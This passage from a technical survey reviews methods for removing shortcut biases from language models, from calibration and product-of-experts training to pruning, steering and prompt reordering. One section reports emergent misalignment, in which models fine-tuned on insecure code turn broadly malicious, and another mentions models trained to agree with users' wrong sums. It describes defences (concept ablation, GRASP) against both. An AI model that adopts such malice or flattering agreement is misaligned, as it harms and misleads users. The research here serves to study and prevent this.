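Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short phrase that indicates the type of question but not its content. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is "because". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability, but mentioning that the bar closed raises the probability of "it was 3 AM" by a larger factor, so "it was 3 AM" gets the higher score.

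This score was the best or joint best on 10 of 16 test sets for the largest GPT-3 model, and on more of them for the three smaller models. Holtzman and colleagues could compare it with contextual calibration on five of those sets. With the largest model, it did better on four and worse on film reviews, with 71.4% against 75.8% for contextual calibration.

PMI scoring did badly on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a sensible continuation of a passage. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% with PMI and 77.2% with average log-probabilities. A language model wrote the wrong continuations, and many are odd even without the passage, so an option's own plausibility is a useful clue. PMI removes that clue because it divides by the option's own probability.

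Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to removing competition between wordings of the same answer. They tested this by reversing the cause-and-effect questions, so that each option came first and the model always scored the same ending. This eliminates the competition, but it changed the accuracy of uncorrected probabilities by only −1.6 to +1.0 points for the four GPT-3 models, whereas PMI had raised accuracy by 1.2 to 6.0 points on the original questions. Competition therefore may not be the main cause, although the reversed sentences are less natural, which could have hidden an improvement.

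### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Other methods do not use a dummy input. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) group unlabelled examples by the probabilities a model gives each label. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of about 0.9 for one group of reviews and about 0.7 for another. The usual threshold of 0.5 labels them all positive. Prototypical calibration fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each group and matches groups to labels for the best total fit, which here makes the 0.7 group negative. A new review gets the label of the group it most probably belongs to.

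Across nine datasets and five models with 0.8 to 176 billion parameters, this method beat uncorrected answers by an average of 13 points and contextual calibration by 6. But with no demonstrations, it lowered the accuracy of BLOOM, the largest model, from 59.0% to 52.9% at classifying questions by type.

Batch calibration is simpler. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's scores for each label over a batch of real inputs and subtract that average:

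$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\left[s(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y \mid x_i)\right],$$

where $s$ is the score on a logarithmic scale and $M$ the number of inputs in the batch. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and about ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results.

They abandoned "N/A" because it carries meaning in tasks with two texts. If both the question and the answer read "N/A", the two match and the model favours "entailment". Dividing by those probabilities then lowers the score for entailment to correct a preference that the model may not have on real text. Random words can also create accidental links between the two texts.

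*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) describes the problem as a label shift: the model ranks the examples well, but its overall rate for each label, $p(y)$, is wrong. According to Song and colleagues' survey, generative calibration estimates this rate by repeated sampling from the model with its prompt. The model then predicts "positive" only if

$$\frac{p(\text{positive} \mid x)}{p(\text{negative} \mid x)} > \frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})}.$$

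If the overall rates are 0.7 and 0.3, "positive" has to be at least 2.3 times as probable as "negative".

### A comparison of four methods

Zhou and colleagues compared four of these methods on 13 tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and one demonstration per class. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

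| Correction | Film reviews, small | QNLI, small | All 13, small | QNLI, large | MRPC, large | All 13, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 81.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | 95.5 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 94.3 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical | 95.7 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 61.0 | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Batch | 95.4 | 82.5 | 74.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 81.1 |

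On film reviews, the choice of method hardly matters. The methods differ on tasks with two or more texts, where calibrating with either kind of dummy input lowered the small model's average. Nearly all of the 13 tasks involve multiple texts, which favours batch calibration. Prototypical calibration was erratic and cut the large model's accuracy on one set of yes/no questions from 90.0% to 64.4%. It also needed more than 500 unlabelled examples to become stable.

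Batch calibration lowered the large model's accuracy on three tasks by 1.6 to 3.0 points, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a stable improvement across all tasks. They also tried scaling the correction by a factor chosen on labelled examples, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction. This raised the small model's average only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but it raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, which shows that the full correction is not always best.

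### PriDe and option letters

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, removes a model's preference for option letters. A straightforward way is to ask each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears beside every letter, and average each option's probabilities. PriDe rotates the options for only a few questions, estimates the letter preference from those, and divides it out of the answer probabilities for the rest.

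It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for the letter times its belief in the option beside it. Over a full rotation, every option appears beside every letter once, so the options contribute equally to each letter's average log-probability. Any difference that remains is the preference:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P(d_i \mid q, x^{I})\right),$$

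where $d_i$ is a letter, $q$ the question, $n$ the number of options and $x^I$ the options in rotation $I$. PriDe averages this over the rotated questions and corrects each remaining question with a single run:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(o_i \mid q, x) \propto \frac{P(d_i \mid q, x)}{\bar{P}_{\text{prior}}(d_i)},$$

where $o_i$ is the option beside letter $d_i$.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B on a two-option question, then 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B after the answers are swapped. The geometric means are 0.57 for A and 0.35 for B, which normalize to a label preference of 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. If the model assigns 0.58 to A and 0.42 to B on a new question, dividing by these preferences and renormalizing gives about 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, so the corrected answer is B.

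The table shows average changes for 20 models answering ARC's science questions without demonstrations. Letter bias is again the standard deviation across letters, in percentage points.

| Method | Runs per question | Letter bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% of questions rotated | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, 40% rotated | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| PriDe, 80% rotated | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 |
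| All questions rotated | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

PriDe achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in bias with little extra computation, but most of its gain in accuracy probably comes from averaging four predictions for the same question. Rotating every question adds 5.7 points, so rotating 40% of them should add about 2.3 of the 2.9 points in the table. Dividing out the letter preference seems to add about one point.

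The results also vary by model. On MMLU, PriDe reduced LLaMA-30B's letter bias from 8.5 to 3.6 and raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 54.0% by rotating the answer options in 5% of the questions. Llama-2-70B started with little bias, and PriDe increased it from 4.1 to 5.7. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second most probable option. It changed 11.8% of LLaMA-30B's answers. Of these, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% went from right to wrong, and the rest stayed wrong.

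### What a correction needs in order to work

All these methods need the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Zheng and colleagues instead sampled 100 answers to each prompt from GPT-3.5-Turbo and used the share of each letter. To handle labels of several tokens, the method in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* adjusts each label's probability for its length before applying contextual calibration.

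The bias also has to be similar across inputs, because these methods apply the same correction to all of them. Fei and colleagues found that the correction for a text should be estimated from strings of random words of similar length. The letter preferences that PriDe estimated carried over fairly well between school subjects, though accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different. The corrections that Bhatt and Ivanova tested seldom transferred well to another prompt format or model, so a developer who edits a prompt should estimate the bias again.

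Correcting answer probabilities requires an assumption about how common each label is. Contextual calibration assumes that an empty input should give every label equal probability. Batch calibration treats any skew in the average prediction as bias, even if the inputs' true labels are skewed the same way.

Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive and the model has no bias. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for 80 of the positive reviews, 0.75 for the other ten, and 0.1 for the ten negative ones, so every answer is right at a threshold of 0.5. Batch calibration averages the scores and moves the threshold to about 0.90. The ten positive reviews at 0.75 are then classified as negative, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

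If the true share of each label, $q(y)$, is known, the remedy is to multiply by it:

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

In the example, $q$ and $p$ nearly cancel out, and the ten reviews stay positive. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* assumes an even split, which it names as its main limitation, because a handful of labelled examples is too few to estimate the true shares. Prototypical calibration should be less vulnerable to an uneven split, because a group's position does not depend on how many examples it contains. Han and colleagues also discard the estimated group sizes when they classify new examples, in case their labels are distributed differently.

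### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these results are for models from 2020 to 2023 that answered immediately. A reasoning model writes a long text first, which leaves little uncertainty to correct in the final answer. If its reasoning ends with "so the review is positive", it might give "positive" a probability of 0.99. Correcting this with the "N/A" values of 0.7 and 0.3 from the first example only lowers it to 0.98. A preference for one answer could also have influenced the reasoning, and correcting the probabilities of the final token doesn't undo that.

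Sampling whole responses would capture such an effect but would take a lot of compute. With 100 samples per prompt, PriDe would need about 1.6 million responses, each with its own chain of thought, to cover MMLU's 14,000 questions. Reasoning also reduces many of these biases without any correction, as Li and colleagues found for position and Huang found for the words "yes" and "no". Few studies seem to have tested calibration directly on the final answers of reasoning models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) uses an alternative that suits such models better, in which the model gets a separate prompt for each option and reasons about whether that option is correct. A four-option question therefore takes four prompts.

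Several recent papers use calibration to diagnose bias. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of computer failures, applies contextual and batch calibration to check whether known label biases explain why some models give nearly the same verdict every time. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests both methods on diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It treats batch calibration as a way to locate the bias rather than "a deployable fix". Bhatt and Ivanova recommend correction for evaluating models, because a higher score after correction shows that the bias was hiding some ability. If the score does not rise, the errors probably have another cause. They estimated each correction from 100 examples and found that small models gained the most.

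Calibration remains practical for models that answer immediately, including the typed decision models of 2026. But it would not make them fully consistent, because a fixed correction removes only a preference that is the same for every question. Changing the order of the options can also affect how a model processes a particular set of them.

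## Changing the model: training objectives and internal components

Calibration applies a fixed correction to a finished model's answers. A developer with access to the weights can also change the model itself, either by changing the training objective so that the shortcut does less to reduce the loss, or by altering the internal components that implement the shortcut. Most tests of new objectives used BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters.

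### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

Product of experts trains the main model together with a second model that sees only the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built such a bias-only model for the overlap shortcut in NLI. It was a linear classifier whose inputs recorded, for example, whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They froze this classifier and trained the main model on the combined prediction

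$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

where $p$ and $b$ are the label probabilities from the main and bias-only models. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. At test time the main model works alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss alone would be $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9, the combined prediction is also 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11. The gradient shrinks to a fifth, so the main model learns little from the example. On an exception, where the bias-only model gives the right label only 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. The main model then has to give the right label 0.9 to bring the combined prediction back to 0.5.

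Reweighting has a similar aim but needs some examples that the bias-only model gets wrong. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a token to MultiNLI that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so reweighting gave them similar weights. When the token was random at test time, reweighting scored 70.4% and product of experts 77.3%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training.

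The product assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. In another test, a second token marked the cases where the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model in those cases, and assigned only 22.5% to the label that the cue indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign a third. Letting the main model learn how much weight to put on $\log b$ fixed this, but on other tasks the model set the weight near zero and learned the shortcut itself. Adding a penalty to discourage this raised the score on reading passages with misleading sentences from 42.5 to 51.8, but lowered the score on ordinary passages from 80.6 to 75.9. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set.

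All these versions require someone to name the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a small model as the bias-only model, since a model with little capacity tends to learn the easy cues. On HANS, the small model relied heavily on word overlap, although nobody had specified that cue.

### Confidence regularisation and adversarial training

Product of experts usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data somewhat, because the main model learns less from examples that fit the shortcut. Confidence regularisation keeps those examples but trains the model to be less certain about them. A teacher model first trains in the ordinary way. When a bias-only model confidently gives the right answer for an example, the method flattens the teacher's probabilities for it, for instance lowering the highest from 0.95 to 0.7. A new model then learns to match the adjusted probabilities.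 *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports a gain of 7 points on HANS with no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

Adversarial training tries to remove the cue from the model's internal representation of the text. One classifier uses the representation to predict the label, and a second, the adversary, uses it to predict the cue. The part of the model that produces the representation trains to minimise

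$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}},$$

so it improves when the adversary does badly. Du and colleagues also use the term for training on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail.

Clark and colleagues object that a cue such as word overlap is part of the task itself, so a model can't simply discard it. They also compared methods on questions about pictures, using training and test data in which the most common answers differ. For questions about sports, for example, the most common answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing". Ordinary training scored 39.2%, two adversarial methods 41.2% and 42.3%, and product of experts with a learned weight 48.7%.

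### Results on HANS

Du and colleagues concluded in 2022 that such methods fell far short of expectations. With BERT-base, accuracy stayed below 70% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. Clark and colleagues' results are consistent with this conclusion. Product of experts raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, and simple reweighting raised it to 69.2%.

In later tests, several of the older methods scored just above 70%. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT-base five times with each method in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. The last column of the table shows how easily a simple classifier can detect word overlap from the model's internal representation, and higher numbers mean easier detection.

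| Training method | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Overlap detectable inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 2.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 3.9 |
| Product of experts with a weak model | 83.8 | 71.8 | 3.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 4.5 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 3.1 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 2.7 |

An overall HANS score can hide large failures. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) raised BERT-base's average from about 63% to 73%. On pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 83.7% for lexical overlap and from 17.8% to 45.2% for constituents, but for subsequences it was still only 26.4%, up from 10.0%. On true entailments with lexical overlap, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 88.4%.

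Using a better pretrained model can help as much as changing the training objective. Du and colleagues cite a finding that RoBERTa-base with ordinary fine-tuning could beat BERT-base trained with these methods on HANS. In Korakakis and colleagues' tests, BERT-large with ordinary training scored 73.8%, more than any older method achieved with BERT-base.

### Debiased models can encode more of the cue

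A model that gives better answers on HANS may still encode the information behind the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from the model's internal representation alone. One such property is whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise.

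The probing score is the number of bits needed to record the property without the representation, divided by the number needed with the probe's help. A score of 1 means the probe doesn't help. For subsequences in MultiNLI, BERT scored 1.9 before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. The debiased version that did best on HANS scored 4.7, although its accuracy on misleading subsequence pairs had risen from 6.5% to 57.6%.

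In six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, the models that improved most on difficult test data also tended to encode more of the cue. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, but each was calculated from only six to eight models, so the weaker ones could be due to chance. Increasing the strength of a single debiasing method made the cue steadily easier to detect, which is better evidence of the link.

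Mendelson and Belinkov accept that this is not necessarily harmful, because a model may need to represent word overlap well to recognise when it is misleading. Du and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from the final layer, which turns the representation into a label. In that case the shortcut would remain in the representation, and later fine-tuning on biased data might make the model rely on it again.

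### Two recent training methods

InterpoLated Learning changes the representation directly. As in Just Train Twice, a first model's mistakes identify the exceptions, here called minority examples, and the rest are majority examples. Each time the main model trains on a majority example $x_i$, the method mixes in a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label:

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j),$$

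where $f$ is the internal representation and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose most harmless comments in a dataset mention men. Blending in harmless comments that mention women weakens the link between "male" and "harmless" while leaving the label correct.

The method also improved larger models. It raised the accuracy of T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. In BERT-base, the cue was slightly harder to detect after training with the method than after ordinary training, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Korakakis and colleagues' claim about noisy data needs replication. They report that mislabelling 5% of the training examples cut the MultiNLI accuracy of an ordinarily trained model from 84.9% to 41.8%, a far larger drop than so little noise normally causes.

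*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses data with several unknown shortcuts, where removing a weak one can leave a model more dependent on a strong one. The method trains a first model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, and a second model to match the first one's predictions and attention. It also randomly masks some of the positions the second model attends to, so that the model doesn't depend on a few fixed positions. MiMu raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7%.

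MiMu's results on paraphrases are more mixed. In the PAWS test, the model must determine whether two questions that share most of their words mean the same thing. Accuracy on pairs with different meanings rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 85.2% to 69.8%, so part of the gain came from the model labeling fewer pairs as duplicates. Reweighting, which requires knowing the cue in advance, scored 50.6% on pairs with different meanings and 89.2% on true paraphrases.

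### Removing neurons and attention heads

Pruning is meant to remove a shortcut from a model that has already learned it. In the usual procedure, which Song and colleagues describe, the developer uses an attribution method such as integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the shortcut answer, then sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a simpler way to find neurons that respond to a planted trigger, by comparing their activity on inputs with and without it.

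*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applied the idea to attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. The researchers planted a shortcut in reviews by linking some actors' names to positive labels and others to negative ones. They located the heads that pushed the answer towards one label, found that these focused mostly on the names, and switched the heads off.

| Review | Name in the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
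|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Linked to positive | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Linked to negative | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative | Linked to positive | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative | Linked to negative | 88.7 | 74.8 |

Removing the heads cut the average accuracy loss from a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed, so the heads contributed little else to the task. Almost all the remaining loss was in negative reviews that named a "positive" actor. Later heads can also take over the function of heads that a developer removes.

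The general objection to pruning is that one neuron often serves several purposes, so removing one that responds to a shortcut word may also damage the model's handling of unrelated words. The actor names were an easy case because a name has no bearing on whether a review is positive. But a good model has to use the components that detect a cue such as "not".

### Adjusting attention to position

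Position bias needs a different intervention, because it affects the whole prompt and no particular word triggers it. Hsieh and colleagues (2024) treat the attention a document receives as its relevance plus an effect of its position. They estimate the position effect by putting a meaningless document in the same place, then subtract it. Suppose the first document gets 6% of the attention and the tenth gets 4%, while a meaningless document gets 5% in first place and 1% in tenth. Subtraction leaves 1% for the first document and 3% for the tenth, so the tenth now ranks higher. This method applies the idea behind contextual calibration to the model's attention instead of its answers.

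PINE, another method from 2024, removes the causal mask between documents so that each can attend to all the others. It also replaces their order in the prompt with an order based on how much attention they receive. The answer then no longer depends on how the user arranged the documents, but it can still be wrong, and the model needs extra computation. The benefit is smaller in the large models of 2026, where a document's position makes little difference to accuracy.

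### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model an unwanted trait along with the intended task. When the trait is broad malice, as when Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning tries to prevent this by finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. During fine-tuning it removes that direction from each activation $h$:

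$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the direction. The model can't use the trait to lower its loss, but it also loses anything else that the direction represents.

The method needs someone to identify the trait first. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose an alternative, GRASP, that requires no labels:

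1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, which learns a small set of changes to the weights and leaves the originals alone.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest single pattern in those changes. It consists of a direction $v$ that the matrix reads from its input and a direction $u$ that it writes to its output.
3. Discard the changes and fine-tune again, removing that pattern from every gradient $g$:

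$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}.$$

The original model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions. GRASP blocks only new reliance on them.

The method assumes that the unwanted trait is the same in every example, that the task is varied, and that the trait is unlikely under the pretrained model. In a set of insecure programs, for example, each program has a different flaw, so learning the task spreads weight changes over many patterns, while the malicious character they share changes the weights in the same way each time. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the strongest pattern of weight change approximates the trait. The error shrinks as the task becomes more varied and the trait becomes stronger.

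GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to zero in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The model still wrote insecure code, its assigned task, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Two versions of concept ablation left 0.5% and 2.4% of answers misaligned, with task scores of 84.8% and 87.3%.

Another test used financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it only to 0.40. GRASP also led to better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 against 0.77 on a five-point scale. However, the model's advice had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so not training on this data at all would have been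 better for both political bias and advice quality.

GRASP always identifies some pattern as the strongest, whether or not it is spurious. If the assumptions fail, that pattern may be part of the task, and blocking it would stop the model from learning something useful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid. They tested broad traits such as malice and political slant, but a cue such as the word "not" in NLI appears in only some examples, so it fits the first assumption less well.

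### Steering individual answers

Steering changes a model's computation or output while it answers, without further training. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) applied it to hospital discharge summaries, which Llama 3.1 8B classified by whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis of these diseases, but changing one word indicating the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 9.7% of documents for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

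Their method estimates at each layer how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no". Let $m_e$ be this preference at an early layer, where the model first seems to commit to an answer, and $m_l$ the preference at the last layer. If the two favour different answers, the method does nothing. Otherwise it calculates a correction

$$e = \begin{cases} m_e & \text{if } |m_l| - |m_e| > \tau \\ -\max(m_e, 0) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

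and adds $2\alpha e$ to the final preference for "yes", where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\tau$ is a threshold. A preference that grows through the layers therefore gets a further push. An early "yes" that does not grow gets a push towards "no". With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an early preference of 2 for "yes", the final preference moves by 2 in one direction or the other.

The method fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct answers. Asking for a chain of thought fixed 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Adding the same correction to every document, as calibration does, made results worse at every strength tested.

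The method fixed 19.8% of errors that depended on the patient's stated gender and only 4.9% of those that did not. A uniform push towards the right answer fixed both kinds at similar rates, which suggests that the method targets the shortcut to some extent. Some of the gain may still have little to do with gender. When the preference grew through the layers, the model's internal preference was for the right answer in most of the cases it got wrong, so the push may just have made the written answer match that preference.

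Much of the shortcut remained. Across all diseases, the share of documents where the answer changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension but rose for two other diseases. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the method needs a fixed set of possible answers.

### Training for consistency

If a shortcut makes a model's answers change with irrelevant details, an obvious remedy is to train the model to answer consistently. But a shortcut can also produce consistent answers, and training the model on those answers could entrench the shortcut.

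In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews with the planted link between ambiance and high ratings that Wichers and colleagues used for inoculation. They then applied consistency training and measured the failure rate on reviews with the link reversed. In five of their methods, the model generated its own training answers, for example by choosing the response it was most confident in or by revising a draft. These methods reduced the failure rate in about half of 173 runs, as would be expected by chance, and the average change was under 4 percentage points.

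Two other methods, both forms of consistency training, used pairs of prompts, one with a biasing cue and one without. Training the model to give the same written answer to both prompts lowered the failure rate by 13.2 points on average, while training it to have the same internal activations raised the rate by 9.5 points. However, neither method reliably weakened or strengthened the planted spurious correlation. For each method, the failure rate changed in the same direction as the average in only 14 of 20 runs, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 12% of the time. The entrenchment in the paper's title comes from a separate experiment on models that had learned to agree with users' wrong sums.

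## Changing the prompt: reordering, reasoning and prompt selection

Many people who use a language model can change only the prompt. Song and colleagues sort the remedies available to these users into three groups: hiding the cue, changing the prompt's format, and searching for a prompt that works well.

### Hiding the cue

If a word triggers a shortcut, the user can mask it. For a concept such as music, the user first has to find the words that go with it. A common measure is the pointwise mutual information between a word $w$ and a concept $c$,

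$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

If "melody" occurs in 1% of all reviews but in 8% of those that mention music, it is eight times as common there as chance would predict, so it is a candidate for masking. However, masking leaves other signs of the concept in the text, and it was the weakest of the three remedies that Zhou and colleagues compared.

Names are harder to mask because they carry information the task needs. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, give the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and ask how the two are related. GPT-3.5 answered "founder", from memory, although the sentence describes a visitor. Their method replaces the names in four steps:

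1. Put a placeholder such as "subject_entity" where each name stood.
2. Ask the model for two entities similar to the original one.
3. Define the placeholder by all three, in shuffled order: "subject_entity" can be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs.
4. Put the definitions before the altered text and ask the question.

The input still indicates that the sentence is about a technology executive and a company, but the model is less likely to retrieve who founded Microsoft. Wang and colleagues tested this on reading questions whose text contradicts what GPT-3.5 had memorised. Without extra task instructions, the method's accuracy was 20.5 percentage points higher than that of the best competing prompt, a simple rewording that attributes the passage to "Bob" and asks for Bob's opinion.

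The definitions are essential. Without them, the model stopped giving memorised answers to questions about relations, but its F1 score (which penalises both missed and false answers) fell from 71.8 to 37.9. The shuffling matters too. When the original names were in the same position in both lists, the model gave memorised answers much more often, presumably because it could pair Gates with Microsoft again. All the test questions conflicted with the model's memory, so the results don't show how much the method hurts performance on ordinary questions, where memory often helps.

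### Label names and instructions

Demonstrations often fit more than one task. If every positive example is a film review and every negative one a restaurant review, the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts of 16 such examples and tested models on cases where the two readings give different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. They tried to steer the models with four changes to the prompt: label names that describe the intended feature, an instruction, a short explanation after each example, and examples that rule out the unintended reading.

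The table shows how often each model followed the intended feature, in percent, where 50 means no preference. "Standard" features are the ones the datasets were built for, such as entailment. "Alternative" features include word overlap, length and punctuation.

| Prompt | GPT-3, standard | text-davinci-002, standard | GPT-3, alternative | text-davinci-002, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "0" and "1" only | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
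| Meaningful label names | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Unambiguous examples | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Instructions barely helped the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow them. Meaningful label names helped in every column, and for text-davinci-002's alternative features they worked slightly better than unambiguous examples. No change fully overcame a strong preference. When told to use an alternative feature, text-davinci-002 did so in only 55% of cases. A practical advantage of these remedies is that users can apply them by naming the intended task, without knowing which shortcut the model would otherwise take.

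Sun and colleagues (2024) recommend nearly the opposite. According to Song and colleagues, the method replaces the first demonstration with a mixed prompt and randomly swaps labels for meaningless symbols, so that the prompt triggers fewer false associations from the model's training. Descriptive names help when the examples leave the task unclear. Symbols may help when the task's usual vocabulary is itself the spurious cue, but they also remove information that the model could use.

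### Asking in several orders

To counter position bias and a preference for option letters, a user can ask the same question with the options in several orders and combine the answers, as in the full rotation that PriDe approximates. The combined answer is the option with the highest average probability,

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{i} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\pi} P(o_i \mid Q, O_\pi),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $O_\pi$ the options in order $\pi$, and $k$ the number of orders. A user who sees only written answers can count votes instead.

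Suppose a model is asked which planet is closest to the Sun. It favours Mercury, but it also doubles the weight of whichever option is labelled A. The table shows the resulting probabilities, in percent, for four rotations of the options.

| Options A to D | Mercury | Venus | Mars | Jupiter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Mercury | 35 | 46 | 12 | 8 | Venus |
| Mars, Jupiter, Mercury, Venus | 39 | 26 | 26 | 9 | Mercury |
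| Jupiter, Mercury, Venus, Mars | 41 | 27 | 14 | 18 | Mercury |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter | 62 | 21 | 10 | 7 | Mercury |
| Average | 44 | 30 | 15 | 10 | Mercury |

Mercury wins by three votes to one and also has the highest average probability. If the model preferred A so strongly that it always chose it, each planet would get one vote. The average probabilities could still distinguish the planets, as long as the model's probabilities still depended somewhat on the content of the options.

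Four options have 24 possible orders, and a vote over all of them gives the same result however the question was originally arranged. Voting over only four rotations takes a sixth as many runs and cancels a simple letter preference. But Mars follows Venus in three of the four orders above, so an effect that depends on neighbouring options can remain. The 24 orders form six such cycles, and starting from a different one could change the winner. With five options the full vote needs 120 runs, and with eight it needs 40,320.

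Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, reduce the cost by processing the question only once. Because of the causal mask, the model's internal values for the question don't depend on the options that come after it, so a program can store them and reuse them for every order. The share of tokens this saves is

$$\frac{(k-1)\,|Q|}{k\,(|Q|+|O|)},$$

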